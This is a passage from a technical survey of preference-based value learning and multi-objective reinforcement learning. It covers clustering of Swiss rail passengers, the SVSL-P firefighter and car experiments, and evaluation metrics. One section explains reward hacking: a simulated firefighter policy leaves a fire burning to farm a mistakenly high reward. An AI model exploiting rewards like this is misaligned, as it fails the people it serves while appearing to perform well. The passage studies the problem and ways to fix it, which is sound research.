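In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program learns the rewards rather than the weights, which are stated with each comparison. In another recent paper, *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao et al. drop the assumption that weights stay constant. Their agent revises its distribution over the weights as circumstances change.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer weights for text-generating models with 16 to 29 given rewards. They test whether the program's stated uncertainty is accurate, which MORAL's experiments didn't do. When simulated people answered exactly as the model assumes, the program's 90 per cent intervals contained the true values about 89 per cent of the time after only 10 or 25 comparisons. Despite this accuracy, a plain maximum-likelihood estimate often produced texts that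 the simulated users liked better. Shen and colleagues also prove that comparisons give no direct information about trade-offs that the compared items never present.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is the closest successor to MORAL's combination of evidence. Its method also starts from demonstrations, but uses them to learn weights on known features, such as a robot arm's distance from a laptop or a person. People who guide a robot can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations are reliable about some features and misleading about others. The method keeps what the demonstrations show about the reliable features, discards what they show about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. Questions chosen by information gain then automatically focus on the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the robot's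 results by 13 per cent after five questions, compared with a method that treated the demonstrations as equally reliable for every feature.

A study with 12 people confirmed the advantage, although the researchers told the program which feature the demonstrations had neglected. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group rated the physical demand of correcting a robot arm by hand at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 for questions against 24.2 for corrections, was too small to be conclusive with so few people.

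Merker and colleagues also tried telling people which feature to focus on. This made the questions easier and improved the learned rewards after ten answers. But someone who considers only the distance to the person doesn't show how much of that distance they would give up to protect the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's results improved over the first few such questions and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, which is what a value weight should express.

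## Finding groups of train passengers with different priorities

Asking well-chosen questions works for one user at a time, but a railway planning a timetable for thousands of passengers needs something coarser, such as a description of the few kinds of passenger it carries. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) developed a method for producing such a description and tried it on the answers of 388 people in Switzerland.

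Each person made nine choices between two train routes, which gives 3,492 choices in all. The survey described each route by its travel time, cost, number of interchanges and headway (the time between one train and the next). According to Apollo, a choice-modelling software package that includes the data, this was a stated choice survey, so real people were making hypothetical choices. Because each choice is a single decision, an alignment function here scores a whole route directly instead of adding up rewards over a sequence of decisions.

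### Why not take the average?

Suppose half the passengers care only about time and the other half only about cost. A fast route scores 0 on time and −10 on cost, a cheap route scores −10 on time and 0 on cost, and an intermediate route scores −4 on both. With the average weights of 0.5 each, the intermediate route scores highest, at −4 against −5 for the others, although no passenger ranks it first. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) gives this as a reason to look for several consensus value systems when people naturally fall into groups.

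Learning a separate value system for every passenger would avoid the problem, but each would be based on only nine answers, and a planner could hardly use 388 of them. Grouping passengers pools their answers, so each value system is based on more evidence. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also expect such groups to exist, because people who grow up in the same social environment tend to acquire similar values. All the groups share one grounding, which keeps their weights comparable.

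### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

The method judges a solution by three numbers, each between 0 and 1.

**Coherence** measures how well the shared grounding fits people's judgements about single values. For each value, it is the share of a person's judgements (such as "this route is more comfortable than that one") that the learned alignment function reproduces, averaged over people.

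**Representativeness** measures how well the groups fit people's actual choices. If $\beta(j)$ is the group of passenger $j$, and $d_j(l)$ is the share of that passenger's choices that the value system of group $l$ gets wrong, then

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} d_j(\beta(j)),$$

where $|J|$ is the number of passengers.

**Conciseness** measures how different the groups are. The difference between two groups is the share of route pairs on which their value systems lead to different choices, and conciseness is this share for the two most similar groups. A value of 0 means that two groups always make the same choices, so one of them is redundant.

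Adding groups usually raises representativeness but lowers conciseness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore look for the highest ratio of conciseness to $(1 - \text{representativeness})$, which is adapted from the Dunn index, a clustering measure. They consider only groundings with the highest possible coherence.

Learning the grounding first and the groups afterwards can fail, as a small example in the paper's supplement shows. A passenger ranks three routes X, Y, Z overall. By time, the order is X, Z, Y, and by comfort it is Y, Z, X. Here are two groundings that fit both the time and comfort orders perfectly.

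| Route | First grounding (time, comfort) | Second grounding (time, comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Y | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Z | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

With weights of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on comfort, the first grounding gives X, Y and Z scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the passenger's ranking. No weights work for the second grounding, because time needs more than half the weight to put X above Y and less than half to put Y above Z. Both groundings have a coherence of 1, so only the passenger's choices can distinguish them.

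### How the program forms the groups

The program keeps a small collection of candidate solutions, each with its own grounding, groups and weights. It picks one, with better candidates more likely to be chosen, and improves it by repeating a short cycle.

1. Assign each passenger to the group whose value system gets the fewest of that passenger's choices wrong.
2. Adjust the weights of every group and the shared grounding to fit the choices better, while pushing the two most similar groups apart.
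3. Check the coherence of each value, and increase the penalty for errors on any value whose coherence has dropped below the best level so far.

This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering procedure. The penalties in the third step are Lagrange multipliers, which turn a constraint into part of the quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i.$$

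$\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}}$ is the loss on the passengers' choices, including the term that separates the groups. $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on judgements about value $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its multiplier. The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum, evidently by mistake, since that would reward a bad grounding. While the program misjudges comfort, the multiplier for comfort grows until distorting comfort to predict choices no longer lowers the total loss. Once coherence is back at its best level, the multiplier slowly shrinks.

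The cycle can get stuck because each step only improves on the current grouping. The program therefore sometimes mutates a candidate before improving it. It either dissolves a group and scatters its members or creates a new group from randomly chosen passengers. It also adds random noise to the weights and the grounding. A new candidate replaces an old one if it is at least as good on every measure and better on one.

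### One group and three groups

The values in the experiment are time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. With a single group, the learned value system matched 80.7 per cent of the choices and put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort. The match rose to 81.5 per cent with two groups and 84.5 per cent with three. The following results for three groups are averaged over ten runs.

| Leading value | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched | On business | Shopping | Mean household income |
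|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 86.5% | 6% | 9% | 75,090 francs |
| Time | 88 | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 79.7% | 23% | 3% | 84,128 francs |
| Cost | 38 | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 81.6% | 3% | 16% | 69,294 francs |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% | 76,508 francs |

(The paper gives incomes in dollars, but the data dictionary from Apollo lists them in Swiss francs a year.)

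Even the two most similar groups disagreed on 42.9 per cent of the route pairs. The researchers used their judgement to choose three groups. Their own ratio was highest for two, but two groups represented people hardly better than one. The program did not find the number of groups by itself, since it always used as many as it was allowed.

Training used no data on trip purpose or income, so the last three columns are a check on whether the groups make sense. The result for business travellers is convincing, since about 20 of the roughly 37 people on business trips landed in the time group, and a random group of the same size would contain about eight. The evidence is weaker for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' conclusion that shoppers prefer cheaper options. They base it on the share of shoppers in the cost group, which is 92 per cent above average, but that group contains only about six shoppers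 instead of an expected three, and a random draw would produce six or more nearly one time in ten. About 24 of the 32 shoppers were in the comfort group.

The same person can also travel for different purposes. Someone may travel on business on Monday and go shopping on Saturday, but the survey recorded only one purpose for each person. The time group may therefore consist less of people who generally value time than of people whose recorded trip was for business.

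The cost group has lower income and fewer cars, which is weak evidence that its members care more about cost. Apollo (2025) fitted a conventional two-group model to the same choices and tested whether commuting and access to a car predict which group a person belongs to. People with a car were somewhat less likely to be in the more price-sensitive group, while commuting made no clear difference. Adding both variables barely improved the model's fit.

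### What does a weight of 0.92 on comfort mean?

The researchers computed every judgement about single values from the route data, and nobody asked the passengers what comfort meant to them or whether they cared about it. The faster route counts as better on time and the cheaper one as better on cost. A route counts as more comfortable if it has both the shorter headway and fewer interchanges. The coherence of 1 in the main experiments therefore means that the program reproduced these rules. It can't show that Swiss passengers share one understanding of comfort, because the researchers applied the same definition to all of them.

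In 28 per cent of cases, neither route was better on both headway and interchanges, and the researchers left the program free to learn which was more comfortable. They suspect this freedom explains why the single group put nearly all its weight on comfort. The learned grounding takes all four route features as input, so in these cases it could rank the cheaper or faster route as more comfortable whenever that matched the passengers' choices. Its measure of comfort would then partly reflect which routes passengers chose, whatever their reasons.

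The open cases can't account for everything. If the single group's predictions came from the comfort ranking alone, then even with every open case right, the program must have been right in about 73 per cent of the other cases, where the rule fixed the answer. So headway and interchanges seem to matter a good deal to these passengers. The paper doesn't report a program whose comfort score could depend only on headway and interchanges, which would show how much of the weight remains.

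Other versions of the single-group experiment show how much the result depends on the grip of the rules.

| Training method | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, no values | none | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower for each |
| Small fixed multipliers | (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Full method | (0, 0, 0.99) | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
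| Grounding first, weights second | not reported | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |

Loosening the rules cut the weight on comfort in half. The last two rows have the same perfect coherence, yet the full method matched passengers' choices 5.7 percentage points more often. The gain must come from what the rules leave open, including the undecided comfort cases and how much routes differ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues see the joint training as an advantage, and for prediction it is. But it also lets passengers' choices help shape what the values mean, so the grounding and the value system are no longer separate in the way they were for the firefighters.

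The judgements record only which route is better, so the scale problem from the firefighter simulation returns. Once the program ranks every pair correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making the differences in score larger, and how large they get depends on when training stops. If the comfort scores came out ten times as large, weights of about 0.12 on time, 0.31 on cost and 0.57 on comfort would give exactly the same choices for the first group.

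Comparisons between groups are safer. All the groups in a run use the same scores, so a change of units multiplies the weight on comfort relative to time by the same factor in each group. The first group does put far more weight on comfort relative to time than the second, whatever the units, but the size of 0.92 alone is not very informative.

Economists avoid this difficulty by expressing trade-offs in money. In another worked example on the same 3,492 choices, Apollo (2025) divided the passengers into two groups of almost equal size and estimated how much each feature of a route influenced their choices. Dividing these estimates by the estimate for cost gives the amounts people would pay.

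| Improvement | First group (51%) | Second group (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour less travel time | 16 francs | 44 francs |
| One interchange fewer | 3.50 francs | 12.30 francs |
| Headway ten minutes shorter | 0.70 francs | 6.80 francs |

All four features clearly mattered in both groups, so 0.92 probably doesn't mean that two thirds of passengers care about little except comfort. The money amounts are also easier to dispute, because a passenger can say whether 12 francs is too much to pay for a direct train.

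### How much does grouping improve prediction?

Using three groups instead of one raised the share of matched choices by 3.8 percentage points. Some of this gain could arise even if passengers had no stable differences, because the program uses the same nine choices to assign each person to a group and to score that group.

Two groups disagree on about four choices out of nine. A passenger who chose at random in those four would match either group on two of them, on average. Picking the better-matching group after seeing the choices would raise that average to 2.75, which adds 8 percentage points to the passenger's score. Real passengers choose more consistently, so the increase would be smaller for them, but the whole gain to explain is only 3.8 points.

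The usual safeguard is to set some choices aside, assign people to groups using the rest, and score only the choices set aside. The paper describes no such split. This also matters for the version without values, which matched 96.4 per cent of the choices, because its networks have roughly 2,700 parameters, enough to memorise many of the 3,492 answers. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later extended the method to sequential decisions, in their paper on societies and multi-objective reinforcement learning, they held back half of each simulated agent's comparisons. On that half, the older algorithm's coherence was about 0.86 for firefighters and between 0.63 and 0.78 for the three values of a simulated car.

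Whether groups help predict new choices depends on what the forecaster knows about the person. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explain this with two equally common types of people. One type chooses the first of two options with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. If the forecaster knows nothing about someone, the forecast probability that they will choose the first option is 50 per cent, the same as without types. If that person has already chosen the first option once, the forecast rises to 82 per cent.

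They found the same pattern in two sets of real choices other than the Swiss one. Models that let priorities vary between people fitted the data far better than models with a single set of priorities. But more than 90 per cent of the improvement came from capturing how one person's choices resemble each other, which doesn't help predict a single choice by a stranger. In one data set, letting priorities vary made predictions of strangers' choices worse. Models with varying priorities did clearly better when they could use a person's earlier choices, and improved with each further choice. A ticket app that has recorded several of a passenger's journeys could therefore benefit from groups like the Swiss ones, while a timetable planner who knows nothing about individual passengers should expect less benefit.

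### Can computation alone find people's values?

Liscio and colleagues divide the task of inferring people's values into three steps: identifying the values that matter, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the results for a society. They argue that data on behaviour are not enough for any of these steps, because people's values are often implicit even to themselves. Many people can express their values only in a concrete situation, and some values emerge only when people discuss an issue. People therefore need guidance in reflecting on their choices and deliberating with others.

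In one example, Amber takes part in an online debate about COVID-19 rules, and a program estimates that her value system differs noticeably from society's as a whole. The list of values may lack the one she cares about, the program may have inferred her values incorrectly from her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the rest. Her software agent shows her which values it found in her arguments and asks questions such as why she voted for a particular proposal. Her answers can lead to a new list of values, a new estimate or a new way of combining people's views.

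The first of these errors could easily have occurred in the Swiss study. A passenger who always picks the direct train may be afraid of missing a connection, or may be travelling with a wheelchair. The program has only three labels, so it will record either reason as a concern for comfort, and the passenger cannot correct it. More choices of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in that label.

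One reply is that the two projects address partly different problems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the three steps of value inference don't include learning a grounding from examples. Someone has to do this before software can use any list of values, however carefully people have deliberated about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note that asking people for feedback during learning encourages self-reflection. A passenger asked which of two routes is more comfortable, and then which she would take, may well notice that she has been paying for comfort she doesn't want. Liscio and colleagues themselves recommend concrete questions over general ones, and they reject only using computation alone.

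This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't apply to the Swiss study, where the researchers' rules supplied all the judgements about values. Even with real judgements, comparisons let people correct what comfort means, but not say that comfort wasn't the reason for their choice. To say that, they would need to give reasons. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues collected written motivations along with choices in a survey about green energy. When a person's choices and motivations conflicted, the researchers gave priority to the values in the motivations, on the view that people who have deliberated reveal their values in the reasons they give.

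The reasons people give are not always reliable either. Liscio and colleagues criticise questionnaires because the answers often don't match what people do. A passenger may write that she chose the slow train for the environment when she chose it because it was cheaper. In later work by Liscio, which AlgoSoc summarises, the program questions participants when their answers and choices conflict.

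## Asking for feedback while the policy is learned

A description of train passengers can be enough for a planner, but software that works for people also has to act. In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the train-passenger method to sequential decisions and added a policy for each group. The new algorithm, SVSL-P, keeps collecting people's feedback while it learns the policies, because the rewards that the older method learned from a fixed set of comparisons led to very bad behaviour.

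### Why a reward can fit the comparisons and still fail

The researchers tried the older method, SVSL, on 15 simulated firefighters. The value systems it learned matched the firefighters' preferences in 91.5 per cent of the comparisons held back from training. The researchers then trained policies to maximise the learned rewards. In ten repetitions, none of these policies achieved a positive total on both professionalism and proximity.

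A reward that is wrong in a few situations still ranks most pairs correctly in a test on comparisons, because the test averages over many steps of ordinary runs. But training a policy searches for the behavior that gets the most reward, so it finds the bad actions whose reward is mistakenly high.

Suppose the program has learned every reward correctly except one. When a single small fire is still burning, it assigns a reward of 0.1 to preparing equipment that is already prepared, although the true reward is −1. An efficient run takes about ten steps and ends when the fire is out and everyone is safe. But the firefighter can score higher under the learned rewards by leaving the last fire burning and preparing the equipment another 40 times, which adds 4 points to the learned total and takes 40 from the true one. Most of the recorded runs came from competent firefighters, who would never do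 this, so the comparisons would hardly have tested that reward.

The same thing happens with language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a model's outputs move further from the texts that people compared as training goes on. It proposes retraining the reward model on the old comparisons every few updates, giving more weight to texts that the current model is likely to write. This improved summaries and chatbot answers without new human judgements. But reweighting can't help with behaviour that is missing from the old comparisons.

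*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) shows that grouping similar users and pooling their answers can still fail when those answers don't cover what the best policy would do. It proposes collecting a little new data interactively.

### One policy for all weights

SVSL-P builds on Pb-MORL, which Ni Mu, Yao Luan and Qing-Shan Jia introduced in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Both algorithms train a weight-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, which takes the state and the value weights as inputs. Someone who wants a different compromise can change the weights without retraining.

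To train this policy, both use an existing method called envelope Q-learning. For every state, action and set of weights, the program keeps a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ that estimates the future return on each objective. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}'),$$

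where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the learned reward vector. The search covers other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ as well as actions. If the program has found a good plan while acting for someone who puts 0.7 on professionalism, and the plan also scores well at 0.6, it can use the plan there too.

To learn $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, Pb-MORL shows a teacher two pieces of behaviour and a weight vector, and the teacher says which piece is better for someone with those weights. Pb-MORL then puts each piece's weighted total reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the reward network on the teacher's answers.

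Stated weights have the advantage of revealing the scale between objectives even when the teacher never makes a mistake. For example, if a teacher prefers the highway when efficiency has a weight of 0.72 but the city route when the weight is 0.74, the two routes tie at some weight in between. This nearly fixes the ratio between the highway's gain in sustainability and its loss in efficiency.

Only a program could answer such questions reliably. Mu and colleagues assume a perfect teacher who can judge any two pieces of behaviour under any weights, and in their experiments a script calculated the answers from the true rewards. A person would have to imagine giving efficiency a weight of 0.72, and the meaning of that weight depends on the units of efficiency and sustainability, which the learning algorithm is supposed to be learning.

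With the scripted teacher, Pb-MORL largely matched an agent trained on the true rewards in three standard test problems, although it covered fewer trade-offs in one where rewards were rare. It achieved a higher average utility than that agent in simulations of an energy store and a motorway. The script derived its comparisons from the same true rewards, so they can't have contained better information. Mu and colleagues suggest that, on the motorway, the agent trained on the true rewards first learned to drive fast, then had to start again when collisions mounted up.

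### Asking people only about their own priorities

In SVSL-P, each agent can keep its own weights. For each pair of firefighter runs, an agent says which is more professional, which better promotes proximity, and which it prefers overall. In principle, the comparisons on single values are enough to find the whole Pareto front. Mu and colleagues prove this for a perfect teacher, because checking whether one policy dominates another only requires comparing them on each objective separately. The overall preferences then show which part of the front suits each agent.

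Unlike stated weights, answers to the simpler questions don't provide a scale, so the size of a learned weight is as hard to interpret as it was with the train passengers.

SVSL-P works as follows, with the settings for the firefighters.

1. Learn a first grounding and first groups from a static dataset, using the clustering method from the train study, until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
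2. Choose one group's weights at random, let the policy take an action for those weights (occasionally a random one), and store the step with its learned rewards.
3. After every 500 steps, choose 11 of the 15 agents at random and question each of them about 300 pairs of recent trajectories.
4. Use the answers to reassign agents to groups and to adjust the groups' weights and the shared grounding.
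5. Recalculate the rewards of all stored steps with the new grounding.
6. Improve the policy by envelope Q-learning on a batch of stored steps, half of them recent. This happens after every action, not only after a round of questions.

The loop continues for 200,000 actions. If the policy learns to prepare equipment 40 times because this earns a high reward, such runs soon appear among the pairs, the agents reject them, and the reward for them falls.

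The preference for recent trajectories comes from Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and compared two usual ways of choosing which movements to ask about. One picked movements at random from the whole memory, and the other picked those on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. Both mostly picked movements the current agent no longer made, so the answers improved the reward in places where the agent did not go. Asking only about recent behaviour worked much better, and in tests with simulated walking robots, taking even 20 per cent of the questions from the whole memory made the results worse.

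This reduces the number of questions, but it makes the learned reward accurate mainly around the current policy, and Hu and colleagues accept that it may differ from the true reward. That could be a drawback for a grounding, which also has to rank poor trajectories correctly.

Step 5 recalculates the stored rewards so that the policy doesn't learn from old mistakes in them. Without this step, the memory would contain the same pointless action with a reward of 0.1 from before the agents' answers and −1 from after them. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng et al., 2026) tested a similar algorithm on a simulated running robot with and without this step, and leaving it out reduced performance modestly.

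Changing the stored weights is much riskier. Some algorithms replace the weights an agent was asked to follow with weights that match the trade-off it achieved, even if the attempt failed. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment and better in only one. For example, a hopping robot asked to balance speed against energy use may fall over after a few dozen steps, and the algorithm then treats the trade-off in that short run as the one requested. After many such falls, the program has trained on only a narrow range of weights. Moving the requested weights a quarter of the way towards the achieved ones restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 cases. SVSL-P avoids the problem by recalculating only the rewards.

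### Hypervolume and maximum utility loss

Since these algorithms produce a set of policies, researchers need to score the whole set. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the set dominates, starting from a reference point that represents a poor result. With two objectives, this is an area. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and two policies have returns of (2, 6) and (5, 3). The first dominates a rectangle with an area of 12. The second dominates one with an area of 15, but 6 of that lies inside the first rectangle, so the hypervolume is 21. Adding a third policy at (4, 5) raises it to 25. A policy below the reference point on any objective adds nothing.

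Maximum utility loss measures the worst case for a user. For each set of weights, take the best weighted total on the true Pareto front and subtract the best one in the learned set. The maximum utility loss is the largest of these differences:

$$\max_{\mathbf{w}} \left[\, \max_{\mathbf{v} \in F^*} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v} \;-\; \max_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v} \,\right],$$

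where $F^*$ is the true front and $F$ the learned one. If the true front consists of all three policies in the example and the program has missed (4, 5), the user who loses most is one with equal weights, who gets 4 instead of 4.5. The maximum utility loss is therefore 0.5.

Hypervolume depends on the units and on the reference point, so figures from different environments can't be compared. Maximum utility loss also depends on the units, but it is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the returns.

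### The firefighters

The 15 firefighters had five value systems, with three agents for each. The researchers chose weights whose best policies together cover every point on the front that a weighted sum can reach. The building has the same 400 states as before, and all the agents answered using the same grounding. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Representativeness | Coherence (professionalism, proximity) | Hypervolume, all policies | Hypervolume, group policies | Maximum utility loss, group policies |
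|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | | | 40.52 | 40.52 | 0 |
| Static data only (SVSL) | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.65 |
| Pb-MORL | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 35.35 | 31.39 | 1.24 |
| SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 38.98 | 38.83 | 0.17 |

"All policies" covers every set of weights an algorithm considered, while "group policies" covers only those it finally assigned to a group of agents. Pb-MORL doesn't form groups, so the researchers gave it 15 evenly spaced sets of weights, matched each firefighter to the best one, and discarded the rest.

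The loss of nearly 47 points with static data fits the explanation about pointless actions. No action earns more than 1 point on either value, and an efficient run takes about ten steps, so a good total is at most about 10. To fall nearly 47 points short of that, the firefighter must spend most of the 50 steps on actions that earn −1.

SVSL matched 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' preferences and Pb-MORL matched 92.2 per cent, but only Pb-MORL produced usable policies. Accuracy on comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a reward will perform when a program acts on it.

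The results don't show how much of SVSL-P's advantage over static data comes from asking about the current policy, because SVSL-P also received far more answers. The static dataset contained 100 comparisons of each kind per agent, while the published settings imply that SVSL-P received about 88,000 more per agent during training. The paper doesn't include the right comparison, which would be a static dataset of the same size.

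Even with SVSL-P, an average of only 47.1 per cent of groups had a policy on the true front, compared with 40.8 per cent with Pb-MORL. Most of SVSL-P's other groups must have had policies close to it, since the maximum utility loss was 0.17.

In some runs, two groups with different value systems also ended up with the same policy. The algorithm merges groups only when none of their weights differ by more than 0.05, and quite different weights can have the same best policy, as with the simulated drivers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask whether such groups should be merged. One of them is redundant for choosing actions, but they may rank second-best options differently, which would matter if their preferred policy became unavailable.

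### The car

The second simulation uses a road grid from *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026). A car has to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) and should avoid bumpy areas (comfort). The simulation had 28 agents with 14 value systems and was again run ten times. Hypervolumes are in units of 100,000.

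| Training | Representativeness | Coherence (achievement, safety, comfort) | Hypervolume, all policies | Hypervolume, group policies | Maximum utility loss, group policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | | | 1.233 | 1.233 | 0 |
| Static data only (SVSL) | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.556 | 0.475 | 18.56 |
| Pb-MORL | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.217 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
| SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.197 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

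Here Pb-MORL's full set of policies was slightly better than SVSL-P's, with a higher hypervolume and a maximum utility loss of 1.10 against 1.15. The difference in maximum utility loss is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in hypervolume is not. Pb-MORL also needed more policies, since it used about seven distinct ones for its groups and SVSL-P about five. (The true front isn't known for the car, so the losses are relative to the front that envelope Q-learning found with the true rewards.)

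The coherence figures are more worrying. Pb-MORL got about a third of the comfort comparisons wrong and SVSL-P a quarter, yet both produced policies almost as good as those trained on the true rewards. A high hypervolume is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward represents comfort accurately. The learned comfort rewards may be good enough for driving acceptably on this grid, but they would be a poor basis for explaining the car's choices or judging other routes.

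### How many questions?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that their algorithm, SVSL-P, needs less intensive feedback than Pb-MORL. Each question is easier to answer, but there are more of them. With the published settings for the firefighters, Pb-MORL requires about 1.5 million judgements. SVSL-P requires three answers for each of about 1.3 million pairs, which is nearly 4 million answers in total, or 264,000 per agent. At ten seconds per answer, each firefighter would need more than 700 hours. The researchers acknowledge that real applications will require fewer questions, but they didn't test how few would be enough.

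*LEMUR* suggests that far fewer answers could be enough. Adikari and colleagues learn one reward for each teacher from that teacher's comparisons alone, and train six policies for different compromises between the teachers. With the same number of questions and policies, LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher than Pb-MORL's in one of four robot and vehicle simulations and similar in the other three. For the running robot, 260 simulated answers per teacher were enough to learn adequate policies.

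The researchers also tested LEMUR with human feedback. Two of them watched short videos of the running robot and answered 200 questions each, in less than half an hour. One favoured speed and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement, and the program learned a recognisable compromise. This was a very small test with people who knew the method well. Each of LEMUR's rewards also represents a whole teacher rather than a single value, like the rewards MORAL learns from demonstrators, so the low number of questions doesn't include the work of learning a separate meaning for each value.

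### Do the policies follow their weights?

Hypervolume is an incomplete measure of weight-conditioned policies because it depends only on the set of outcomes, not on which weights produced each one. A program that drove fast when given a high weight on safety, and safely when given a high weight on speed, would have the same hypervolume as one that did the opposite. Maximum utility loss, as defined above, has the same weakness, because it is computed as if each user got the best policy in the set for them, even when their weights would produce a different one.

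de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested this in three video games. They gave a trained policy 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the return on it. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, and 0 means that the weight makes no consistent difference.

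| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| Team battle game | death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

The Tetris policy followed its weights, but in Snake, a higher weight on corpses tended to reduce the return on them, and in the battle game, the weight on towers made almost no difference. In both Snake and the battle game, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned policy (1.33 against 0.37 in the battle game).

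de las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that badly designed rewards may explain the inverted result in Snake. A short calculation shows that the policy must also have been far from optimal. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the best return for weights $\mathbf{w}$, and $\mathbf{v}'$ the best return for weights $\mathbf{w}'$. Then $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v} \geq \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}'$ and $\mathbf{w}'^{\top}\mathbf{v}' \geq \mathbf{w}'^{\top}\mathbf{v}$, and adding the two gives

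$$(\mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w})^{\top}(\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}) \geq 0.$$

Raising the weight on one objective while leaving the others unchanged can't lower the best policy's return on that objective. (Rescaling the weights to sum to one doesn't affect which policy is best.) This holds for any rewards, so bad rewards could at most have made the best policies harder to find.

One reason for such failures may be that programs add up the objectives too early. Suppose an action is 2 points better than average on speed and 1.8 points worse on energy. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted sum is only 0.1, so the policy learns almost nothing from an action with large effects on both. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this kind of cancellation removed 50 to 65 per cent of the learning signal at every update. It concludes that the networks are large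 enough to represent the right behaviour, and that training should keep the objectives separate for longer.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't report how closely SVSL-P's policy follows its weights. The groups are well spread out on the front they drew for the firefighters, which would be unlikely if the policy ignored its weights. A stricter test would run the policy with each agent's group weights, score the result under that agent's true weights, and compare that score with the best one possible.

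## Judges who cannot rank two behaviours

The simulated firefighters could always rank two runs by preference, but people often can't rank their options, especially when their values conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of someone who could study to become a lawyer or a philosopher. It calls two options incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other.

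A small improvement shows the difference between incomparable and equally good options. If the city route and the highway were equally good, cutting the highway's fuel consumption slightly would make it better. But a driver torn between saving time and saving fuel will probably still be torn. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this doesn't prove incomparability, because "better than" may simply be vague. Suppose a driver thinks that efficiency matters somewhere between two and three times as much as sustainability. The two routes tie at a ratio of about 2.7, which is inside that range, so the driver can't rank them. A small improvement to the highway only moves the tie to about 2.8, which is still inside the range. On either account, a program shouldn't record the driver's answer as a tie.

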